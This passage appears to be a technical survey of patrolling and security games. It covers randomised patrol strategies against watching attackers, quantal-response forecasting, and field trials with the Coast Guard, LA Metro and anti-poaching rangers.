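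In the one-off game, a longer shift never helps the patroller, since it only gives the attacker more moments to choose from. In the periodic game, some periods force the patroller to waste time. On a ring of four rooms with $m = 2$, the patroller intercepts half of all attacks if the period is even but only 5/12 if it is three, because the patroller must then stand still at least once to return to the starting room in three steps.

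### Attacks anywhere along a road

A thief can tap a pipeline at any point. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2020) lets the attacker strike any point of a network of total length $\mu$ for a time $\alpha$, against a patrol that moves at unit speed. By picking the point uniformly at random, the attacker keeps the value of the game, which is the probability of interception, to at most $\alpha/\mu$, because the patrol covers at most a length $\alpha$ during the attack.

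If a tour covers every road exactly once, the patroller reaches this limit by following it from a random starting point. A single straight road has no such tour. With $\mu = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, its value is 1/3, and joining its two ends into a ring raises the value to 1/2.

Most road networks have no such tour. On these networks, a longer tour can catch an attacker more often than the postman tour, which is the shortest one that covers every road at least once. Take the six distances of the three-target example as six pipelines with a total length of 23. The postman tour has length 30, because it has to cover 7 units twice. An attacker who needs three hours will choose a pipeline that this tour covers only once, and the patrol will catch him with probability 3/30, or 10%. If the patrol instead follows a tour of length 46 that covers every pipeline exactly twice and never turns back on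 itself, at least nine hours pass between two visits to the same point. The patrol then catches any three-hour attack with probability $2 \times 3/46 = 3/23$, or about 13%, which is the upper limit.

Alpern and colleagues prove that every network without dead ends has a tour of this kind. They extend the solution to networks with dead ends when attacks are short. For longer attacks, they solve many tree-shaped networks and have a conjecture for the rest. Spacing several patrols evenly along the same tour multiplies the interception probability by the number of patrols, as long as the gaps between visits stay longer than the attack.

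### Random attackers and strategic ones

An attacker does not always know how long an attack will take. In 2013, Lin and colleagues let the length of an attack vary at random. They also distinguished *random* attackers, who choose each location with a known probability, from *strategic* attackers, who play against the patrol.

Variation in attack length hurts the patroller. On a ring of four rooms, a patroller who starts in a random room and walks around the ring catches an attack of $m$ periods with probability $m/4$, up to a maximum of 1. If every attack takes four periods, the patroller catches all of them. If half take two periods and half take six, the average is still four, but the patroller catches only 75%, because periods beyond the fourth don't raise the chance of catching an attack.

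The type of attacker determines how much the patrol has to randomise. Random attackers strike any room at any time with equal probability, and against them the patroller on this ring can always walk clockwise on the same timetable and intercept half of all two-period attacks. A strategic attacker who knows that timetable always succeeds, but if the patroller starts at a random point each night, the patrol again intercepts half of the attacks. If the attacker can also see the patroller, a random starting point no longer helps, because the attacker waits until the patroller leaves a room and then attacks it.

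### Attackers who watch and wait

In the 1970s, New York City put a uniformed policeman on every subway train of ten cars. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern and Katsikas, 2018) reports that, at least in the first months, he walked from the first car to the last and back again. This would have been an excellent patrol against a mugger who could not see him. If a mugging took 17 periods, where a period is the time needed to walk one car, the formula for rooms in a row gives an interception probability of 17/18, or 94%. But a mugger in an end car who waits until the policeman has just left has 17 free periods, enough to finish the mugging, and is never caught.

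In *Patrolling security games*, Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012) model an attacker who can wait before attacking. Each target $t$ has a value for the defender, a value for the attacker and an intrusion time $d(t)$. In every turn, the patroller moves to a neighbouring node while the attacker either waits or enters a target. The game has no last turn. The attacker knows the patrol strategy and sees every move, but cannot predict the patroller's random choices. If the patroller reaches the target within $d(t)$ turns of the attacker entering it, the attacker receives a small penalty. Otherwise the attacker gets the target's value. The defender commits to a strategy first, as in the Stackelberg games above.

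Before randomising, the defender should check whether a fixed route can return to every target before an attack there could finish. If it can, even an attacker who knows the whole timetable would be caught at any target and does best to stay away. In the three-target example, a patrol that drove A–B–C–A without going home would return to each target every 13 hours, so it would defeat any attack that takes at least that long. Basilico and colleagues found such routes for networks of up to about 500 targets, usually within ten seconds. They classed the problem as NP-complete, but a later proof showed that it is PSPACE-complete, and so probably harder.

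When no fixed route works, the patrol has to be random at every step. The simplest version is a *Markov chain* (strictly, a first-order one), in which the odds for the next move depend only on where the patrol is now. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, and $M_w(i)$ the probability that a patrol now at $i$ misses target $t$ in its next $w$ moves. Then

$$M_0(i) = 1, \qquad M_w(i) = \sum_{j \ne t} p_{ij}\, M_{w-1}(j),$$

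and the patrol catches an intruder at $t$ with probability $1 - M_{d(t)}(i)$. The attacker looks through all pairs of patrol position and target for the one with the highest expected payoff. A single position from which the patrol cannot reach some target in time is enough to ruin the strategy, since the attacker can wait until the patrol is there. This is why the next move has to stay unpredictable everywhere and not only on average.

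The probabilities in this formula multiply one another, so the optimisation problem is non-convex and hard to solve. By discarding useless moves, Basilico and colleagues solved it for networks of up to 75 nodes and 15 targets, and approximately for up to 166 nodes and 30 targets. They report that these patrols reach at least 99% and 86%, respectively, of the quality of the best patrols with a longer memory. They measure quality as the total value of the targets that the defender keeps, so even poor patrols score highly. With 15 equally valuable targets, a patrol that never catches anybody still keeps 14 of them, or 93%. A score of 99% is therefore weak evidence about the share of attackers caught.

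### How much a patrol has to remember

A Markov chain can be suboptimal even with only three rooms. Suppose the patroller can move between any two rooms or stay put, and every attack takes two periods. Looping through all three rooms catches two thirds of attacks if the attacker can't observe the patroller, but none if the attacker can. Choosing each next room at random with probability 1/3 catches $1 - (2/3)^2 = 5/9$ of attacks.

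Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, found a better patrol that uses a clock. In even periods the patroller chooses between rooms 0 and 2, and in odd periods between rooms 1 and 2, taking room 2 with probability $1-p$ each time. Any two consecutive periods include one of each kind. The patrol therefore catches an attack on room 0 or room 1 with probability $p$ and an attack on room 2 with probability $1 - (1-(1-p))^2 = 1 - p^2$. These are equal when

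$$p = \frac{\sqrt 5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.618,$$

the golden ratio, and Brázdil and colleagues prove that no strategy does better. The attacker's view of the patrol costs the defender about five percentage points, the difference between 0.667 and 0.618. The patroller's present position gives the attacker no help at all, because the odds depend only on the clock.

Basilico and colleagues had concluded that the defender gains nothing by using the past when every room connects to every other, but the clock patrol contradicts this. They had also assumed that remembering a fixed number of recent nodes is enough on any graph, provided that number is large enough. Brázdil and colleagues disprove this with an example of five rooms, where attacks take two periods in two of the rooms and three periods in the other three. In the best patrol, one rota alternates between the two quick rooms and another cycles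 through the three slow ones. Both rotas advance every period, and the patroller tosses a coin each period to decide which to follow. Any attack spans exactly one turn of its room, so the patrol catches it with probability 1/2. A patroller who chose among all five rooms with equal probability each period would catch only 9/25 of attacks on the quick rooms.

This patrol needs a clock that counts to six. Intuitively, remembering the visited rooms is not enough, because the coin may pick the quick rooms many times in a row, and a patroller who remembers only those visits loses count in the rota of slow rooms. An attacker who watches can wait for such a run.

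The upper limit behind this result is easy to derive. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of periods that the patrol spends at node $i$, and $\tau_i$ the length of an attack there. During an attack at a time chosen without looking at the patrol, the patrol makes $\pi_i \tau_i$ visits to the node on average, so the probability of at least one visit cannot be larger. John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game*, prove this limit for Markov chains. To catch attackers with probability $c$ everywhere, the patrol needs $\pi_i \ge c/\tau_i$ at every node, and as the shares sum to 1,

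$$c \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\tau_i}.$$

For the five rooms, this gives $1/(2/2 + 3/3) = 1/2$, which the two rotas attain.

For general graphs, Brázdil and colleagues prove that the defender always has an optimal strategy and that finite-memory strategies can come arbitrarily close to it. Their method for finding such a strategy takes time exponential in the size of the game. A fast method is unlikely to exist, because it could be used to solve an NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph has a loop that visits every node exactly once. If a graph with $n$ nodes has such a loop and attacks have length $n$, the defender can catch every attacker. Otherwise, the attacker succeeds with probability at least $1/n$, so a method with an error below $1/n$ would reveal whether the loop exists.

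The problem is much easier when the patroller can go directly from any place to any other, as a guard can when switching between camera feeds. The planner splits the places into groups, solves each group and mixes the solutions, as with the two rotas above. Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm needs only the number of places with each attack length, so multiplying the number of doors by a thousand adds only a few digits to its input. It is optimal when, for every $k$, the number of places with attack length $k$ is a multiple of $k$.

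### Lobbies, uniforms and locks

In a building where several wings open off one lobby, an ordinary Markov chain is optimal. The patroller always returns from a wing to the lobby and then chooses wing $j$ with probability $q_j$. An attack that takes $\tau_j$ periods gives the patrol $\lfloor \tau_j/2 \rfloor$ chances to choose the right wing, and so John and colleagues choose the odds to equalise

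$$1 - (1-q_j)^{\lfloor \tau_j/2 \rfloor}$$

across the wings. If attacks in three wings take 2, 4 and 6 periods, the patrol should go to them with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, and it catches half of all attackers. An attack of five periods is no harder for the attacker than one of four, because the patrol can reach a given wing only in every second period.

The planner can use the same formula to decide where to put locks. If the planner could move a lock that delays the attacker by two periods from the slowest wing to the fastest, all three attacks would take four periods. A patroller who chose each wing with equal odds would then catch $1 - (2/3)^2 = 5/9$ of attackers. John and colleagues give algorithms for choosing defences and patrol odds together on lobbies and some other graphs.

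Alpern and Katsikas study a weaker attacker, who stands at the chosen spot and sees the patroller only there. The attacker waits until the patroller has been away for a chosen number of periods and then strikes. With three wings off a lobby and attacks that last two periods, this wait should be two periods. After one period away, the patroller is certain to be next door in the lobby, but after two the patroller has probably gone into another wing.

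The patroller should linger in the lobby to make this less certain. The best patrol of this type stays in the lobby with probability 0.45 in each period and enters each wing with probability 0.18. It still catches only 10% of attackers, compared with a third if the attacker could not see the patroller. The difference arises partly because this attacker starts in a period when the patroller is visibly absent, which leaves the patrol only one period to intervene. In the game of Brázdil and colleagues, the attack begins after the observation. This timing changes the effective length of an attack by one period, so planners have to check it when they compare results from different papers.

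Seeing the patroller nearby does not always help the attacker. Alpern and colleagues (2020) note that this information made no difference in Lin's 2019 model of a perimeter.

### When the attacker also chooses how long to stay

A thief stripping copper from a building site gains more the longer the theft lasts. *Patrol Security Game*, a 2024 preprint, models a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses the site, starting time and duration of the attack. At site $j$, the attacker gains $h_j(t)$ in the $t$-th period of the attack. If the patrol arrives, the attack ends and the attacker incurs a penalty $M$.

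With no penalty, the attacker stays until the patrol comes. If $h_j$ is constant, the expected payoff is $h_j$ times the expected wait for the patrol, and the defender's problem depends on what the attacker can see:

- With *full visibility*, the attacker always knows where the patrol is. The payoff is $h_j$ times the expected *hitting time*, the time the patrol takes to reach $j$ from its present position. The defender has to minimise the largest of these products over all pairs of positions and sites, which is an open problem.
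- With *local visibility*, the attacker waits at a site and starts when the patrol leaves. The payoff is $h_j$ times the expected *return time*, which is $1/\pi_j$ if every move takes one period. The best patrol visits each site in proportion to its value. If the values 10, 6 and 4 were hourly gains and every trip took an hour, the patrol would spend half of its visits at A, 30% at B and 20% at C, and the attacker would expect 20 at any of them.
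- With *no visibility*, the attacker strikes at a random moment in the patrol's schedule, and the wait is an average over the patrol's possible positions.

For an attacker with no visibility, the preprint equates the expected payoff with the largest $h_j$ times the *Kemeny constant*, the average time that the patrol needs to reach a site drawn according to its own visit frequencies. This is incorrect in general, since the average wait can differ between sites. Suppose a patroller guards three rooms in a row, always returning from an end to the middle and then picking an end at random. The average wait is 1.5 periods in the middle and 3.5 at either end, and the Kemeny constant is 2.5. The attacker can choose an end room and expect a wait of 3.5 periods. The defender should therefore minimise the largest value-weighted average wait at any site, rather than the Kemeny constant. The two objectives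 agree on a ring of equally valuable rooms, where every room has the same average wait.

The penalty makes randomness valuable. Suppose a site is worth 1 per period and the patrol visits it either every third period on a regular schedule or with probability 1/3 in each period. The attacker starts just after a visit.

| Penalty | Attacker's payoff, regular visits | Attacker's payoff, random visits |
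|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 0 |

If visits are regular, the attacker works for two periods and leaves before the next visit, so no penalty can prevent the attack. If visits are random, the attacker gains 1 from each extra period but loses a third of the penalty on average, so a penalty of 3 makes the attack pointless. Without a penalty, the two schedules are equally good for the patroller.

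In general, the defender wants both short waits and unpredictable visits, and these goals conflict. The preprint has four algorithms, each with a setting that trades one for the other:

1. Take a short tour through all the sites and skip each site at random with a fixed probability.
2. Generate a random tree that connects the sites, with a preference for short links, and walk around it. Then generate another.
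3. Record how much an attacker could have collected at each site since the last visit, and choose the next site at random in a way that favours keeping these amounts small. A version without randomness finds the best fixed schedule, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of sites.
4. Train a neural network to build short tours, with a bonus for varied ones. Training took about 80 minutes on one graphics card.

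If sites have different values, the algorithms first sort them into groups and visit the groups in turn.

The tests used 30 random sites and the 77 neighbourhoods of Denver, whose values came from crime records. The baselines were a Markov chain with the smallest Kemeny constant and one with the greatest randomness. When gains were constant over time, the Kemeny chain did about as well as the new algorithms against attackers with local or no visibility, but it did far worse when gains grew with time. In one such setting, the attacker gained about 4 times as much against the Kemeny chain as against a simple fixed tour, and about a quarter as much against the neural network as against the tour. None of the four algorithms was best in every test, but the third was strongest when the penalty was high and the attacker could see the patrol. With 100 sites or more, the solver for the Kemeny chain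 did not converge.

These comparisons somewhat favour the new algorithms, because each generated eight to ten schedules with different settings, while the baselines have no such setting to tune and were designed for constant gains. When a patrol is based on a tour, an attacker who remembers the current lap also knows which sites the patrol has already passed and will probably not visit again soon. If the simulated attacker used only the patrol's present position, the payoffs reported for these patrols are too low for an attacker who remembers the lap.

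### Patrols with a hidden state

In a patrol modelled as a Markov chain, the next move depends only on the current room. A patroller in the middle of a corridor therefore ignores which end he came from, so he turns round half the time and makes slow progress. *Lifting* fixes this by giving the chain several copies of the same room, for example one for "heading left" and one for "heading right". The odds for the next move depend on the copy, which an observer cannot see directly. *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2026) applies this old technique to patrols.

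In a corridor of four rooms, with visits in proportion to the number of neighbours each room has, the ordinary chain has a Kemeny constant of 25/6, an average of about 4.2 periods. The lifted chain, which copies the two middle rooms, lowers this average to 47/18, about 2.6. The gap grows quickly with the corridor's length. For ten rooms, the formulas give an average of 28.2 periods with the ordinary chain and 6.5 with the lifted one.

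John and colleagues prove that the best lifted version of a chain is never worse than the original, whether the planner wants a low Kemeny constant, a high probability of capture or unpredictable return times. They also limit the possible gain. For an ordinary chain $P$,

$$\frac{1}{2\Phi(P)} \;\le\; \text{best lifted Kemeny constant} \;\le\; \text{Kemeny constant of } P,$$

where the *conductance* $\Phi(P)$ measures how easily the patrol gets through its worst bottleneck. For the four rooms, the bottleneck is the middle of the corridor. The patrol crosses from the left half to the right half in one period out of six, and it spends half its time on each side, so $\Phi = (1/6)/(1/2 \times 1/2) = 2/3$ and the lower limit is 0.75. That is a long way below the 2.6 achieved, so the limit mostly tells the planner when lifting cannot help much.

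The fastest lifted patrol in the corridor, with an average of 47/18, is the subway policeman's walk from end to end and back without ever turning early. An attacker who watches an end room always beats this patrol, so speed alone is a poor goal against someone who can see the patrol. The results on capture probability are more relevant because they are for an attacker who picks the best moment and place, given the patrol's position.

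| Network | Average time to reach a site, ordinary → lifted | Capture probability, ordinary → lifted |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 12 police locations, all roads | 22.3 → 21.3 minutes | 17.3% → 18.1% |
| San Francisco, only roads of up to 4 minutes | 22.6 → 22.1 minutes | 7.3% → 9.4% |
| Building at the University of Coimbra, 18 locations | 315 → 72 seconds | 6% → 26% |

On 10-node random networks, the gains were also larger when there were fewer links. This makes sense because a patroller with many ways to leave a room benefits less from keeping track of its direction. Optimising for capture probability took 30 to 50 seconds on these small networks, several times as long as for an ordinary chain.

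The 26% figure assumes an attacker who sees which room the patrol is in but not which copy of that room. John and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They prove that an attacker who records the patrol's movements and fits an ordinary Markov chain to them will recover the original chain and underestimate the risk of capture. In Coimbra, such an attacker would expect a 6% risk but face 26%.

The deception depends on the attacker being rather careless, because in a corridor anyone who remembers where the patroller was a moment ago knows which way he is heading. A subway passenger might calculate that the policeman turns round in the middle cars half the time, but would surely notice that he never does. A planner who expects lookouts should assume that the attacker also knows the copy, and compute the capture probability for the worst copy instead of the average one. The gain from lifting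 may then be smaller, but the published results do not show by how much.

### Which attacker to plan for

| What the attacker sees | Where this is plausible | What the patrol needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the odds, from long experience | Plainclothes officers, unmarked cars, small drones, attackers who commit themselves far from the target | An efficient tour with a random start |
| The patrol when it is at the target | Uniformed guards indoors, marked cars in a city, an attacker who works alone and waits on the spot | Unpredictable return times at every target |
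| The patrol everywhere | Vehicles in open country, lookouts with phones, hacked cameras or trackers | An unpredictable next move from every position |

The attack length matters as much as the row. If an attack takes longer than the patrol's whole circuit, it fails whatever the attacker sees, and a fixed tour is the simplest answer. For very short attacks, no patrol helps much, and locks or alarms are probably a better use of money.

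If the planner is unsure how much attackers can see, it is safer to assume too much visibility than too little. In the three-room example, the clock patrol catches 61.8% of attackers whether or not they can see it. The loop with a random start catches 66.7% of those who cannot see it and none of those who can. Guarding against attackers who can see the patrol therefore lowers the catch rate against those who cannot by only about five percentage points. The loss is likely to be larger in long corridors, where the patrol has little freedom to vary its path.

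The night patrols at Soysambu, which poachers can see and hear from afar, belong in the last row, as does any patrol with an attacker's lookout at its gate. If the crew in the three-target example keeps to the route drawn at dusk, a lookout who sees which road it takes does as much damage as the corrupt ranger described earlier. The crew could prevent this only if it could change its route after leaving.

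## Estimating attack probabilities and testing patrols in the field

In a patrolling game, attack probabilities describe how likely a rational opponent would be to attack each target. A police force or a park usually uses the term to mean a forecast of where real people will strike. The two can differ greatly for the same patrol.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Security games often forecast attacks with *quantal response*, a model of human choice that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey applied to games in 1995. Attackers who follow it choose better targets more often, but sometimes choose worse ones:

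$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

Here $U_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff at target $i$, given the coverage probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the attacker's *sensitivity* to payoffs. At zero sensitivity, the attacker picks each target with equal probability. As sensitivity grows, attacks concentrate on the target with the highest $U_i$.

At the equilibrium coverage of the three-target example, the attacker expects a payoff of 3.75 at A and B and 2.5 at C. With a sensitivity of 1, the exponential terms are 42.5 for A and B and 12.2 for C, so the attack probabilities are 0.437, 0.437 and 0.125. The expected loss falls from 3.75 to 3.59 because about one attack in eight now goes to C.

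| Sensitivity | Forecast attacks on A, B, C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 3.33 |
| 1 | 43.7%, 43.7%, 12.5% | 3.59 |
| 4 | 49.8%, 49.8%, 0.3% | 3.75 |

Even at high sensitivity, the forecast doesn't approach the equilibrium attack probabilities of 37.5% and 62.5%. At those probabilities the defender can't gain by changing routes, while quantal response depends only on the attacker's payoffs, which are the same at A and B.

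A defender who trusts the forecast can adjust the patrol to it. At a sensitivity of 1, the best mixture of the two maximal routes goes to A on about 64% of nights and has an expected loss of 3.58. The adjustment reduces the expected loss by less than 0.02 if the forecast is right and increases it by 0.10 if the attacker never makes mistakes, so it is hardly worth making in this small game. It can matter much more in larger games with more uneven payoffs.

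The sensitivity estimate depends on the payoff scale. If the planner multiplied every value by ten, a sensitivity of 1 would become 0.1 for the same attackers. An estimate from one port or park therefore does not carry over to another unless planners measure payoffs the same way in both.

### Why a forecast alone gives a fixed route

A planner who treats the forecast of 0.437, 0.437 and 0.125 as fixed makes the same mistake as the one who trusted last year's records. Under that forecast, the trip to A protects 4.37 on average and the B–C loop 3.12. With fixed attack probabilities, a mixture of routes protects the average of what its routes protect, so it can't do better than the best single route. The planner therefore sends every patrol to A and expects to lose 3.12. If the attackers notice and keep following the same formula, 88% of attacks move to B and the loss rises to 5.75.

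Making the forecast depend on the patrol fixes this. When $q_i$ is a function of the coverage, more patrols at A push attacks towards B and C, and the planner accounts for this when choosing the route probabilities. The best plan is then usually a mixture of routes, but it can still be a fixed route if attackers barely respond to patrols. For instance, if C were worth 5 and attackers chose at random, the defender's best plan would be to drive the B–C loop every night.

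Planners can also impose randomness directly. *Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, 2014) gives the example of an air marshal service that wants to cover at most 30% of the flights out of one airport. Such limits keep patrols spread out even if the behaviour model is wrong, but they don't determine which spread is best.

### Learning how attackers choose

The planner estimates the sensitivity as the value that makes the observed attacks most likely. Suppose the defender has used the equilibrium patrol for a year and knows about all 100 attacks. A and B are equally attractive, so the estimate depends only on how many attacks went to C, not on how the rest divide between A and B. Ten attacks on C give a sensitivity of 1.20, and fifteen give 0.83. The planner learns less from the attacks when the patrol makes the targets more equally attractive.

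Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers can choose the patrol. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes an online game in which people attacked one of eight targets guarded by three guards. The players saw the exact patrol probabilities and won or lost ten cents per point. The researchers tested seven sets of payoffs with 40 players each. In all seven, patrols based on quantal response did better than patrols that assumed a perfectly rational attacker, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

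These players had a few dollars at stake and no experience of crime. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) also tested security intelligence experts. The experts chose more rationally than online workers, but patrols based on a fitted behaviour model still beat those that assumed perfect rationality. Their advantage over MATCH was smaller. MATCH limits the defender's losses from an attacker's mistakes without predicting those mistakes. In a new game with more targets, the fitted model outperformed MATCH only with enough new data.

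The model that Nguyen and colleagues fitted replaces the expected payoff in the formula with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, all of which a person can easily see. The weights can change the forecast a lot. If attackers give a weight of 1 to a target's value and −10 to its coverage probability, and ignore penalties, they strike A about 80% of the time at the equilibrium coverage, although A and B have the same expected payoff.

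People also differ from one another. Yang used data from about 760 online players, each of whom played 25 to 30 games. A model with one set of weights for everybody gave the targets that people actually chose a typical probability of 19% in games outside the fitting data. With separate weights for each player, this rose to 32%. Yang therefore treats poachers as a population whose weights follow a normal distribution, and estimates that distribution from two kinds of record:

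- *Identified* records come from poachers whom rangers catch and who confess where they set their snares. A few confessions are enough to estimate one person's weights, but such records are rare.
- *Anonymous* records are snares without a known owner. They are much more common, but can describe only the population as a whole.

Rangers are most likely to catch the poachers who avoid patrols least, so a population estimate based on records of identified poachers will probably understate how much poachers avoid patrols.

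### Records show where the patrols went

A park's attack records depend on where its crews patrol as well as on where poachers strike. Suppose attackers strike A, B and C with the forecast probabilities above, the defender uses the equilibrium patrol, and the crew finds only the attacks at targets it visits that night.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actual attacks | 43.7% | 43.7% | 12.5% |
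| Nights with a patrol | 62.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Share of recorded attacks | 56.4% | 33.9% | 9.7% |

A planner who reads the last row as attack probabilities will send more patrols to A, and the next year's records will then show even more attacks there. If the patrol went to A every night, all recorded attacks would be at A.

In this example, the planner can correct the records by dividing each count by the share of nights with a patrol, but only if the crew finds every attack at a target it visits. A ranger can walk past a snare in long grass, and the chance of finding it depends on the terrain and on how long the patrol stays. The planner cannot correct the records for a place that nobody visits. At Soysambu, Harmsen and colleagues compared the rangers' records with a research team's data, and the records appeared to underestimate snaring.

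A fitted model can also misidentify the cause of attacks even when the records are accurate. A model fitted to the rhino kills near ranger camps in Sabi Sand might treat the rangers' presence as a cause of poaching and move patrols accordingly, when the real cause may be the collusion that Kuiper and colleagues suspect.

### Quantal response with route limits

When the forecast depends on coverage, the planner's problem is no longer a linear program. The expected loss is now a ratio:

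$$L(c) = \frac{\sum_i f_i(c_i)\, v_i(1-c_i)}{\sum_i f_i(c_i)}, \qquad f_i(c_i) = e^{\lambda v_i (1-c_i)}.$$

The method that Yang sets out starts by removing the fraction. A patrol has a loss of at most $r$ exactly when

$$\sum_i f_i(c_i)\,\bigl(v_i(1-c_i) - r\bigr) \le 0.$$

The program checks whether any patrol satisfies this for a given $r$, then halves the interval of possible values and checks again. In the three-target example, the equilibrium patrol satisfies it at $r = 3.6$, and no patrol does at $r = 3.5$. Each term in the sum depends on a single coverage probability, so the program can approximate each curve with straight segments and solve the result as a mixed-integer program. Fifteen segments per target were enough in Yang's tests.

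Yang and colleagues handle the route limits with BLADE, which repeats the cycle of checking coverage and adding cuts described earlier, but solves the quantal response problem in each round. The best coverage under the cuts found so far gives an optimistic bound. BLADE also computes a feasible plan from the patrols that each check generates, which gives a pessimistic bound. It stops when the two bounds are close enough.

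Like the earlier check, the basic version of BLADE treats a missing percentage point of coverage as equally serious at every target. A refined version weights each target by how strongly its coverage affects the defender's payoff, which cut the average number of rounds from 29 to 23 in games with 60 targets.

Yang compared the refined version with branch-and-price on random games in which each air marshal could cover two flights. With quantal response attackers, branch-and-price could not finish the games with 80 flights within 50 minutes. With a more complicated attacker model, it could not finish even the games with 20 flights, which BLADE solved in under seven seconds. Branch-and-price must regenerate columns at every node of a tree that grows exponentially with the number of targets, while BLADE generates them only when it checks a coverage vector.

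Routes with a distance limit are much harder to search than two-flight schedules. Cuts are probably still faster than branch-and-price for these routes, because branch-and-price would have to run the same searches more often.

### Boat patrols in Boston

The US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a patrol planner based on quantal response, in the port of Boston in April 2011. An and colleagues believe it was the first security system in regular use to drop the assumption that attackers are perfectly rational.

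Each patrol starts and ends at a base area and must finish within a fixed time. On the way, the crew visits other areas and carries out an activity in each one. Longer activities are more likely to stop an attack but leave less time for other areas. The program ignores the order of the visits, since it doesn't affect the payoffs, and drops any patrol that another patrol equals or beats in every area. Once it has the probabilities, it picks the order and the departure hour at random to make the boats harder to predict.

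Nobody had attack data with which to estimate the sensitivity. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour suggested considering a broad range, and An and colleagues settled on 0.5 to 4. They then chose 1.5, the assumed value whose patrol did best on average across that range. This is a reasonable way to choose without data, but it means the forecast of attacks on Boston rests on an assumption about terrorists rather than on observations of their behaviour.

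The evaluation compared visits per day to each patrol area before and after the change. Before the change, patrols followed a weekly pattern, with many on one day and few on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared, and the ranking of areas by visits stayed much the same from day to day. The published charts omit the number of visits for security reasons. The Coast Guard also redrew the areas at the same time, so the two charts do not show the same areas. The steadier ranking is better evidence that the game's weights affected the patrols than the loss of the weekly pattern, which any random schedule would have produced.

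A Coast Guard team playing attackers linked to al-Qaeda judged that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues don't report by how much. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before. Port businesses said the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although the number of boats had not increased. The mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol. An and colleagues credit the improvement to the guidance and the new schedule together, so the effect of the schedule alone is unknown.

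### Fare inspections in Los Angeles

The strongest comparison comes from the Los Angeles Metro, which at the time had no barriers to stop people boarding without a ticket. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, tested schedules there with sheriff's officers on 21 weekdays. They used the game's schedule on 11 days and a schedule in which each possible move was equally likely on the other 10. The two kinds of schedule ran on neighbouring days at the same hours.

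In an earlier trial, interruptions broke four of the five fixed schedules, usually because an officer had to write a citation or make an arrest and missed the next train. The new system therefore computed a plan for every place and time at which an officer might end up, and a smartphone app showed the next move after a delay. Delays averaged 12 minutes. Officers requested an updated schedule after a delay 18 times on days when they used the game's schedules and 16 times on days when they used random schedules.

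| Average per 30 minutes | Game schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures (warnings, citations and arrests) | 15.52 | 9.55 |

The game's schedule led to 63% more captures. Nearly all of the increase came from checking more people, since about 16% of the passengers checked had no valid ticket under either schedule. The game's schedule put officers where there were more passengers, which suits a planner who wants fare revenue, but the trial gives no evidence that it was better at finding trains with higher evasion rates.

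The officers could also reject a schedule and ask for another. They did this on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never on the days with the game's schedules. The random schedules therefore did worse even with some help from the officers' judgement. The officers' choices also suggest that they found the game's schedules sensible.

Random moves are a weak baseline, however. Sending officers to the busiest stations might have matched the game's schedule over a few weeks, but Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test this. They argue that such a plan would fail once passengers learned it, which is plausible but would take a longer trial to show. They also treated each half hour as a separate observation in their significance tests. Half hours on the same day share the same officers and crowds, so the effective sample size is closer to 21 than to the fifty or so they used. A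 difference of 63% would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

*Security Games in the Field*, a companion paper by Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, describes a scheduler for transit patrols that covers fare evasion, terrorism and ordinary crime. The scheduler does not plan the officers' breaks, which any full shift needs.

### Ranger patrols in Uganda and Malaysia

PAWS, the anti-poaching planner, began with Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, where rangers tested it in 2014. Yang's version divides the park into squares of one square kilometre. A square attracts poachers if it holds many animals and lies close to their starting point, since they have to carry the meat home. Rangers patrol with fixed probabilities for about a month, record the snares they find, and then update the model and the patrol.

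Yang reports that neighbours tell poachers when the rangers leave and where they are going. The model allows for poachers who know the patrol probabilities, but not for poachers who know the day's route. The earlier calculation for a corrupt ranger shows how much damage that knowledge can do. The model also treats the whole park as grassland, although people can walk much further in grass than in hilly forest.

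Terrain became the central problem in the later version that Fang and colleagues describe, which rangers used in Malaysian forest, because a straight line between two squares may cross a ravine. The planner therefore built routes from features that people can walk along, such as ridges and streams, counted climbing as well as distance, and kept each patrol within what a team could do in a day. Rangers found more signs of human activity per kilometre on these patrols than on earlier ones in the area. This is good evidence that the routes were walkable and led to the right places, but weaker evidence for the game model, because better knowledge of where poachers walk would raise the number of finds even without randomisation.

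In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested the forecasts in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They grouped blocks of land by predicted risk and sent rangers to patrol the blocks without telling the rangers the ratings. The rangers generally found more signs of poaching for the same effort in blocks with higher predicted risk. Comparing finds with effort removes part of the bias in ordinary patrol records, and hiding the ratings prevents rangers from searching harder where they expect snares. The test shows that the forecasts can rank places by risk, but it did not measure how poachers would respond after months of patrols based on them.

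### Detections and deterrence

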